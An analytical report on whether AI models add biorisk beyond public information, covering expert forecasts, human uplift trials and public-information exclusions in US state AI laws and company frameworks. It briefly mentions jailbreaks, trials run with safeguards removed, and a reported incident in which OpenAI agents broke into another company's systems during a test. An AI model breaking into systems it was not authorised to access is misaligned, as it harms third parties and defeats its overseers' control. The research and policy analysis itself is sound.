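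### What forecasters expect

There is no good data for most of the numbers in the formula, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the result directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), collected between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

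The institute asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under thirteen scenarios in which AI models had reached some level of ability by early 2026, and how much safeguards would help.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
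| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4 per cent |

The last row combines several safeguards. Developers would have to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought that together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But this scenario assumes that nobody can download a frontier model, and open-weight models have since come close to the frontier, so the 0.4 per cent may be out of reach.

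The experts' estimates are rough. They were slightly more worried by a high score on a written test than by half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus, which is odd. Most of them also underestimated how fast AI would improve. They expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

By the experts' own figures, that result should have raised the risk to about 1.5 per cent. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute asked 77 forecasters a similar question some months later, their median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. This may be because the group was different and had a larger share of superforecasters, or perhaps because a test result seems less alarming once it has happened and no epidemic has followed.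 The forecasters' answers also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent.

Parry and colleagues questioned the forecasters again after a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from using language models. Most had expected the models to help considerably more. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent. The first panel had underestimated how soon models would do well on tests, and the second had overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. Because these errors are in opposite directions, it is hard to know how to correct the estimates.

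The forecasters also considered a future trial in which novices with AI succeeded five times as often as novices without it. Given that result, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The formula can explain why the estimate rose less than fivefold. A fivefold gain in novices' skill multiplies only the novices' part of the total, and doesn't change the risk from people who were already skilled or from laboratory accidents, which Parry and colleagues also counted as human-caused.

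### Small percentages and large harms

A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent sounds larger when described as a fivefold increase than as 1.2 percentage points. Because the question covered only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, the rise also means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

Righetti estimates that AI coaching would raise the annual chance of an epidemic by less than one percentage point. But he thinks such an epidemic might kill around 2.5 million people, so expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 8,000. On Righetti's baseline of about 2,000 deaths, a model that raised the risk by only 10 per cent would add about 200 expected deaths a year.

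A large percentage increase in the chance of success can also mean a small increase in harm. In the invented example, the poorly informed attackers became 4.75 times as likely to succeed. Suppose they had also been a tenth as skilled as the well-informed group, as real novices might be. Their expected deaths would rise from 4 a year to 19, an increase of 15. The well-informed group's chance of success rose by only 19 per cent, but this added 30 expected deaths a year.

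## Experiments comparing AI with the internet

Researchers estimate the chance of success with and without a language model by giving some people the internet and others both the internet and a model, then setting everyone the same task. The task may be to write a plan, answer questions on a computer or do physical work in a laboratory. The largest gains from AI have been in the written and computer tasks. In the one large laboratory trial so far, people with AI completed the main task about as rarely as people without it.

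### Plans written with the models of 2023

RAND's 2024 study was a red-team exercise, in which participants played the attackers. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. But with only 15 teams, the study was unlikely to detect anything except a very large effect, and the language models it tested dated from the summer of 2023.

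OpenAI recruited individuals instead of teams for its GPT-4 trial. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. Outside specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

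The experts seem to have gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but they used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary version. Its refusals could account for the difference. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so they were not typical undergraduates.

Answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and contain more relevant details. OpenAI's researchers warned that this might not reflect better knowledge, because someone using a search engine can find a detail without writing it down. They also acknowledged that a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

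### Anthropic's planning trials

In 2025 Anthropic reported much larger gains from its own planning trials. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards, so refusals could not lower the scores.

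The ratios don't show how good the plans were. A 2.53-fold improvement could raise a score from 4 to 10 out of 100, which would still mean a hopeless plan, or from 35 to 89. The groups were also very small, and one exceptional participant can dominate the average of a group of ten, as happened in the trial of Reflection's Beam model. A convincing mistake could also earn marks if the graders missed it.

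### A threshold set in advance

Even with a precise ratio, someone still has to decide how large a gain is worrying. A developer that decides this after seeing its results may be tempted to set the threshold just above them. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, a team led by Amazon, published a method that sets the threshold in advance. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Before the trial starts, the researchers define who counts as a non-expert, what a plan has to cover and how large an improvement counts as "material uplift".

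The team tested the method on an Amazon model before its release and obtained usable data from 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon. For biology, non-experts had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Forty-five of them wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Another 45 wrote a plan without the model only, and 49 wrote one with the model only. Everyone working without the model could use an ordinary search engine. Specialists scored each plan without knowing how its author had produced it.

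The three groups let the researchers measure two gains. *Generative uplift* is the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch. To measure it, they compare the plans people wrote with the model from the outset to all the first-day plans people wrote without it. *Revisionist uplift* is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan, so they compare each revised plan to its first draft. A model that is good at one may be bad at the other. A serviceable outline might help someone who doesn't know where to start, but it would be useless to someone who already has an outline and needs to find the flaw in it. In at least one of the four domains, the two measurements moved in opposite directions.

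The method still relies on group averages, but a difference between them isn't enough to count as material uplift. The gain on at least one measure, such as accuracy or the estimated likelihood of success, must be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons. Some supplementary criteria don't compare groups. One counts how often the model's instruction reaches the standard of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

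In biology, specialists gave that rating or a higher one in 19 per cent of cases, above the team's limit of 10 per cent. But no biological measure met the test for material uplift. Only the radiological plans did, and Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters until it no longer crossed the threshold.

The rule is good at preventing false alarms, but it can miss a large relative rise in a small risk. The estimated likelihood of delivering a weapon runs from 0 to 100 per cent, so the model has to raise it by at least ten percentage points to meet the threshold. An increase from 2 to 8 per cent would quadruple the likelihood but not meet the threshold. In biology, the lowest average rating for plans written with the model was 7 per cent, which would have been too low even if the plans written without the model had scored zero.

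A different weakness of the revisionist comparison is that nobody revised a plan without the model. People often improve a draft when they return to it after a break, so the measured uplift includes improvement that would have happened without AI. This bias makes uplift look larger, so it can't explain the negative result in biology, but it would matter in a trial that found uplift.

### Questions answered on a computer

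Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as philosophy and English, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single computing task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Participants given AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

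AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a large gain that made right answers about three and a half times as common. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they grow faster than the chance itself.

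On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while expert virologists had scored 22 per cent. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without it, while experts had scored 31 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

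The main weakness is that ten people produced all the answers to the written questions. Some of them also found questions from two of the tests online, though the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. Refusals probably made little difference, because about nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

### Work in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab had about three days to do a common laboratory task, making bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

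Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's final total as three, but its counts add up to two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what novices could do alone. The researchers presented the pilot mainly as a test of whether such a trial was feasible.

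*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts. All were novices, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. They blocked all AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI search summaries.

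The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers chose safe materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. They could try as often as they liked.

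Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of the three middle tasks, the core sequence, as their main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this difference in success rates was statistically significant.

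The trial did not include obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

### The trials side by side

In each of these trials, the control group had the internet without AI.

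| Trial | Participants | AI models | Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Models from 2023 | Attack plan | No significant difference (p = 0.64) | Very few teams |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written tasks | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant | Only the experts had a model that never refused |
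| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acquisition plan | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's | Tiny groups |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | o1 | Laboratory task with bacteria | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without | Ten people, some of whom had expert help |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several from 2025 | Questions and computing tasks | Accuracy over 17 per cent with AI, about 5 per cent without | Ten people answered all the written questions |
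| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Several from mid-2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence with AI, 6.6 per cent without | Too few people finished |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 non-experts in biology | Amazon model before release | Attack plan | No material uplift in biology | The threshold can miss large relative gains |

### Why the results differ

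The gap between the results of the early planning studies and Anthropic's might come from the models, which were about two years newer in Anthropic's studies. It might also come from refusals or from the time allowed, which was up to two days in Anthropic's trials and half an hour per task in OpenAI's. The trials differ in too many ways to separate these causes. Newer models don't guarantee a gain, since in 2026 Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology.

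The most likely explanation for the contrast between the computer study and the large laboratory trial is that a model can do a written test itself. A novice who copies a correct answer gets full marks without understanding it. On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices it was helping, so they would often have done better to submit its answer unchanged. In a laboratory, the user has to carry out the advice, notice what happened and describe it well enough to get more good advice. Zhang's participants and Hong's used largely the same models, so model age can't explain the contrast.

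Hong's participants had trouble with all of this. The models gave them usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

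Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text.

Written tests have also become much less useful as a warning. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests and clearly outscored human experts. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write such questions in technical language. A novice may be unable to describe a problem that way.

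Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers reported their results. AI raised accuracy in the computer study by about 12 percentage points and success at growing cells by about 14. The gain in accuracy looks far larger because accuracy started from 5 per cent, while success at growing cells started from 55. The real null result in the laboratory was on the full core sequence, where hardly anyone succeeded with or without AI.

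AI may also have helped participants make progress on tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An attacker with no deadline might eventually turn such progress into success, but the trial ended after eight weeks, so it can't show how often this would happen.

### What a null result can rule out

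A non-significant result means that the data would not be very surprising if AI made no difference, but they might be equally unsurprising if it made a large one, particularly in a small trial. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, which would have given them 90 per cent power with around 75 people in each group. Only nine people in the whole trial completed it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12, the researchers would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, by their own calculation. If AI had tripled the odds, they would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

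The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The researchers had planned for an increase from 19 to 40 per cent, a ratio of about 2.1. This is inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative gain they had expected.

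Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the previous one by coincidence.) The interval includes both no effect, which would be a ratio of 1, and a doubling. On the model's assumptions, there is about an 85 per cent probability that AI helps at least a little. Because the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the data, it deserves less weight than one registered in advance, although several versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. The trial doesn't prove that AI is no help, because a ratio of 1 is only one value in a wide range and isn't the most likely one.

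The trial is more informative about absolute gains than about relative ones. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Experts and superforecasters surveyed before the results had predicted a gain of 15 points, from 12 to 27 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. But a gain of 7 points on a base of 6.6 per cent would still double the number of novices who succeed, and with it the risk from that group.

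### What people managed with only the internet

The internet groups directly test the argument from public availability. If public information were enough for novices, these groups should have done well. The table gives the completion rate for each task in Hong's trial, partly calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78 per cent | 82 per cent |
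| Growing cells | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Assembling DNA | 18 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Measuring RNA | 7 per cent | 10 per cent |

More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. This surprised Hong and colleagues, who had assumed that growing cells depended on skills people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping a sample sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. So public material, including videos, can convey more tacit knowledge than some people debating the issue have supposed.

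Participants did much worse on the later tasks. Only five of the 76 completed the core sequence, though they had a fully equipped laboratory and were paid for their time. The public information must have been enough for those five. The other 71 had the same access, but some of their failures must have been due to poor technique and lack of time rather than information they couldn't find or understand. The RNA task, for example, opened only in the second half of the trial.

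The internet group's results also differ somewhat from what a real attacker would achieve. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, so they lacked a source of help that ordinary users have. On the other hand, they did not have to find a laboratory, pay for materials or hide what they were doing.

Participants in the computer study handled no materials, so it tested their use of information separately from manual skill. Even so, those using the internet scored only about 5 per cent overall. OpenAI based its description of biorisk information as easily accessible on participants who had all studied biology at university. Zhang's novices, who also had internet access, could answer very few of the questions.

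The AI group had no advantage in one long virology exercise, for which Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key published paper at the start. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent, which was not a meaningful difference. The researchers think that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading comprehension exercise. If they are right, people without AI could use the paper once they had it, and much of AI's advantage elsewhere came from helping people find the right information. That would count against the usability assumption, because the paper was just as public before participants were given it.

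This result comes from only one exercise, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions. Its participants had scientific or technical backgrounds, so the result may not hold for the philosophers and English graduates who answered the written questions.

### Trials of newer models

The recent trials with human participants, including Amazon's and the Beam trial of November 2026, have tested written plans. No completed laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by that month, when Reflection described its own trial as at an early stage. The best laboratory evidence is therefore still about models from mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of Hong's trial.

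Without waiting for such a trial, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment. The company's own assessments now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. The reviewers still urged Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants.

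Such trials are slow. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models. A laboratory trial can show fairly well what last year's models added to the internet, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has to judge what it adds before anyone could run a trial.

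## Public availability in law and in company safety rules

Lawmakers and AI companies also had to decide how much risk models add before anyone could run good trials, and some wrote the argument from public availability into their rules. California law doesn't require developers to count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public could have got elsewhere in much the same form. How much this exempts depends on who must be able to get the information, how similar the form must be and which other sources count.

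### Federal advice on open-weight models

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, and the NTIA asked for public comments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, dated 27 March 2024, accepts much of the evidence behind the argument from public availability. It acknowledges that in the few small studies available, people with leading language models did not plan attacks significantly better than people with search engines.

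The center objected that current models were "a poor proxy" for the ones that would soon follow. It noted that in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, experts with the model scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of planning, though not significantly. This is weak evidence, because the same people produced the answers for all five, so the results were not independent. The center's other points were stronger. Nobody had tested a language model trained specifically on virology papers, or a language model working together with a biological design tool. Laboratory automation was also reducing the practical skill that a user needed.

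It also warned that a developer's safety choices might not last once the weights were public. The makers of Evo, a biological design tool, had left certain viruses out of its training data, but less than a month after release, somebody had trained it further on data from a class of viruses that infect humans.

The center recommended preparing narrow export controls on the weights of the most dangerous future models, but not imposing them yet. It thought officials should first consider whether similar models would be available from countries that the United States and its partners could not control. It also noted that the Australia Group's software controls exclude software "in the public domain". Read literally, this exclusion would let a developer take a model outside the controls by publishing it.

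The NTIA's July 2024 report advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. Its safety chapter, *Public Safety*, states that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "relative to open source information resources on the Internet".

That finding was stronger than the evidence supported. The same chapter says it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with what people can find through search engines and closed models. A footnote to the finding gives a counterexample, Google's protein-structure tool AlphaFold. For the comparison with search engines, the chapter cites RAND's study of 15 teams, which could have detected only a very large effect. The NTIA could fairly have said that no study had shown uplift, which would still have supported its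 advice to keep watching.

The NTIA limited its finding to the models of the time. It warned that later models might pose risks if they became much better at multi-step reasoning, because they could then combine information in new ways. By April 2025, OpenAI was saying that "reasoning advances" had unlocked new capabilities in its models. The finding therefore applies to older models that lacked one of the abilities the NTIA was worried about.

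### The exclusions in state law

While the NTIA was finishing its report, California's legislature was debating SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. According to *my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the bill, it excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without the help of a covered model or anything derived from one. A covered model was one large and expensive enough for the bill to regulate.

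The post points out that a developer could still have been liable for public information that an ordinary person could not have obtained, although many people read the bill as exempting public information. The question never reached a court because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

Exactly a year later, the governor signed SB 53 (California Governor's Office, 2025), which is mostly about disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments of new models and report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model might do so, for example, by giving "expert-level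 assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

*California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) excludes risks from information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, which is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model like those behind chatbots. Legislators added the exclusion by amendment. An analysis for the California Legislature lists it with other changes that mostly narrowed the bill, such as dropping a requirement for independent audits. The analysis describes the test as "substantially the same form", which is a little stricter than the law's "substantially similar form".

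New York then copied the exclusion in California's SB 53 word for word into its amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the act with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, and that legislators got some stronger measures restored. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027.

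Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely tracks the definitions in the other two laws, which suggests that it treats public information the same way. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying with the law (see Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)), a requirement that California dropped. The auditor may then have to judge whether a developer was right to leave out a risk because the information was public.

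### A guide from forty papers

Suppose a potter wants to reproduce a medieval glaze. Nobody has published instructions, but forty chemistry and archaeology papers each contain a small part of the method. A chatbot reads them all and writes her a guide that works. If these laws were about glazes, would their exclusion for publicly available information cover the guide?

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and New York's act |
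|---|---|---|
| Accessible to whom? | "An ordinary person", reasonably | The public, with no particular reader specified |
| In how similar a form? | No requirement | "Substantially similar" |
| From which sources? | Anything except the models the bill regulated and their derivatives | Anything except a foundation model |
| Is the guide excluded? | Probably not | Probably not, unless a similar guide is already public |

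Whether the exclusions apply depends on whether "information" means the separate facts or the whole guide. If it means the facts, both exclusions probably apply, since anyone can access the papers. But a bare fact has hardly any form, so this reading would make the phrase "in a substantially similar form" in SB 53 almost redundant. The law makes more sense if "information" means what the model wrote, and none of the forty papers contains anything like the guide. A company that tells reporters the facts in a chat were public, as Google did in April 2026, has therefore not shown that the exclusion applies.

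The forty papers, which span two disciplines, don't have a form similar to a set of instructions that a potter can follow, even if together they contain everything in the guide. The phrase "a source" in SB 53 doesn't settle whether the papers can be counted together, because courts often read the singular in a statute as including the plural.

SB 1047 had no test of form, but its "ordinary person" standard would probably have led to the same answer. An ordinary person can open forty papers but can't reasonably be expected to find them all, understand them and combine them. A developer's lawyer would argue that "accessible" means only that a person can obtain the text. The bill didn't specify which meaning applied, so courts would have had to resolve the same ambiguity that exists in the public debate.

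The two tests differ more clearly if a museum published a similar guide for specialists in 1987 and a library has put a scan online. The potter would never have found it, and might not have understood it if she had. SB 53 would probably still exclude the chatbot's guide, because the law doesn't specify who must be able to use the public version. SB 1047 probably would not have excluded it. SB 53 is therefore stricter than SB 1047 about the form of the public version, but more lenient about who must be able to find and understand it.

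SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ in what counts as another source. Under SB 1047, a chatbot too small for the bill to regulate could have counted, as long as it was not derived from a larger model. As small chatbots improved, more of what large ones wrote would have become exempt. SB 53 prevents this by ruling out foundation models of any size as sources. But if someone pastes a chatbot's guide into a website, it is unclear whether the source is the website or the chatbot. If the website counts, the exclusion will grow as people publish more AI-written text, because SB 53 has no cut-off date.

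Suppose the potter follows the guide and the glaze cracks. She sends the chatbot a photograph, and it tells her that she let the kiln cool too fast. This advice is about her pot, so it probably isn't public in a similar form. The exclusion covers information that the public could already get, and it doesn't depend on a model supplying nothing else. Help with a user's own failed attempt could therefore still count towards a catastrophic risk.

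Even if a model's advice falls outside the exclusion, the risk must also be foreseeable and material and reach the thresholds for deaths or damage. If it does, these laws mainly require the developer to assess, manage and disclose the risk. The New York act does not forbid a developer to release a model just because the risk exists.

Developers also have some freedom in applying the test, at least at first, because New York's act defines sixteen terms but not "publicly accessible" or "substantially similar form." The act lets companies write their own thresholds but makes those thresholds enforceable. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework.

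### What companies compare their models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a fixed baseline. One of its five criteria for deciding which kinds of risk the company tracks most closely is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not achieve the outcome with existing tools and resources, "e.g., available as of 2021", without frontier AI. The comparison takes into account the scale of the outcome, who is attempting it and how much it would cost.

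The criterion considers who is attempting the task, which makes it very different from the usual claim about public information. If an expert could do something with published papers in 2021 and a novice could not, then a novice doing it with AI is net new, whether or not the model revealed an unpublished fact.

OpenAI also uses 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology. A model reaches High if, compared with unlimited access to that year's tools, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so they may have more training than the philosophy and English graduates in Zhang's trial. The higher threshold, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process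 of making a biological threat without human intervention.

The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so a rival's chatbot can't raise it. A new OpenAI model that merely matches an existing one still reaches High if both help novices enough. The drawback is that researchers can no longer give volunteers the internet of 2021. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for their internet-only group, a reasonable substitute, but the group still had the websites and videos of 2025.

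OpenAI's safeguards can change even though its threshold is fixed. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The overall-risk condition matters most, because OpenAI could easily stay more protective than a rival with no safeguards. Baseline drift can therefore still affect OpenAI's decisions, but only after the company publicly says it is making an exception.

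OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one of the influences on its five criteria. Meta's test is whether a model uniquely enables a catastrophic outcome, which is harder to meet than OpenAI's criteria because a model can help a great deal without being the only source of that help. If two developers release equally capable models on the same day, neither model uniquely enables anything the other can do. Meta also begins its assessments by identifying comparable models, so its baseline can rise whenever rivals' models improve.

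Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with non-novel weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. The distinction is based on the kind of weapon, so a rival's release doesn't move a model out of CB-1. But deciding whether help is significant still requires a comparison. In its 2025 planning trials, Anthropic compared people using Claude with people who had only the internet. That baseline can also change as AI summaries and AI-written pages spread online, though probably more slowly than a baseline of rival models.

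| Company | Test | Baseline | Can it drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats (High) | Tools available in 2021 | The threshold can't, but a rival's release may lead to weaker safeguards |
| Meta | Whether the model uniquely enables the outcome | Other available means, including comparable models | Yes, as rivals improve |
| Anthropic | Significant help with non-novel weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2) | The internet without Claude, in its 2025 trials | Yes, as AI-written material spreads online |

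Companies can also revise their rules. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, New York will require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In September, however, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework's thresholds to its newest model in *Path to Astra*.

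### Where the forty papers fit in OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, or gives experts minor help. Tiers 2 and 3 use the same descriptions as High and Critical.

If the potter's guide were about biology, it would be hard to assign to a tier because it fits examples under both Tier 1 and Tier 2. The Tier 1 examples include a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains" and step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which is roughly what the potter received. The Tier 2 examples include accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals, and which lets the user troubleshoot successfully.

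The full descriptions of the tiers presumably take priority over the examples. If so, OpenAI has to decide whether the guide would enable a novice to succeed, which it can't tell from reading the guide. The words "within distinct domains" may also matter, because the forty papers came from two fields. Combining results across fields is harder for a beginner than collecting them within one, so a model that does it well adds more.

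The reader in this example is a non-specialist, similar to the "ordinary person" in SB 1047. SB 53 doesn't mention such a reader, so OpenAI is complying with SB 53 using a standard closer to the one in SB 1047, which never became law. A model might reach Tier 2 by helping beginners who couldn't have used a specialist manual, even though SB 53 excludes the risk because that manual is online.

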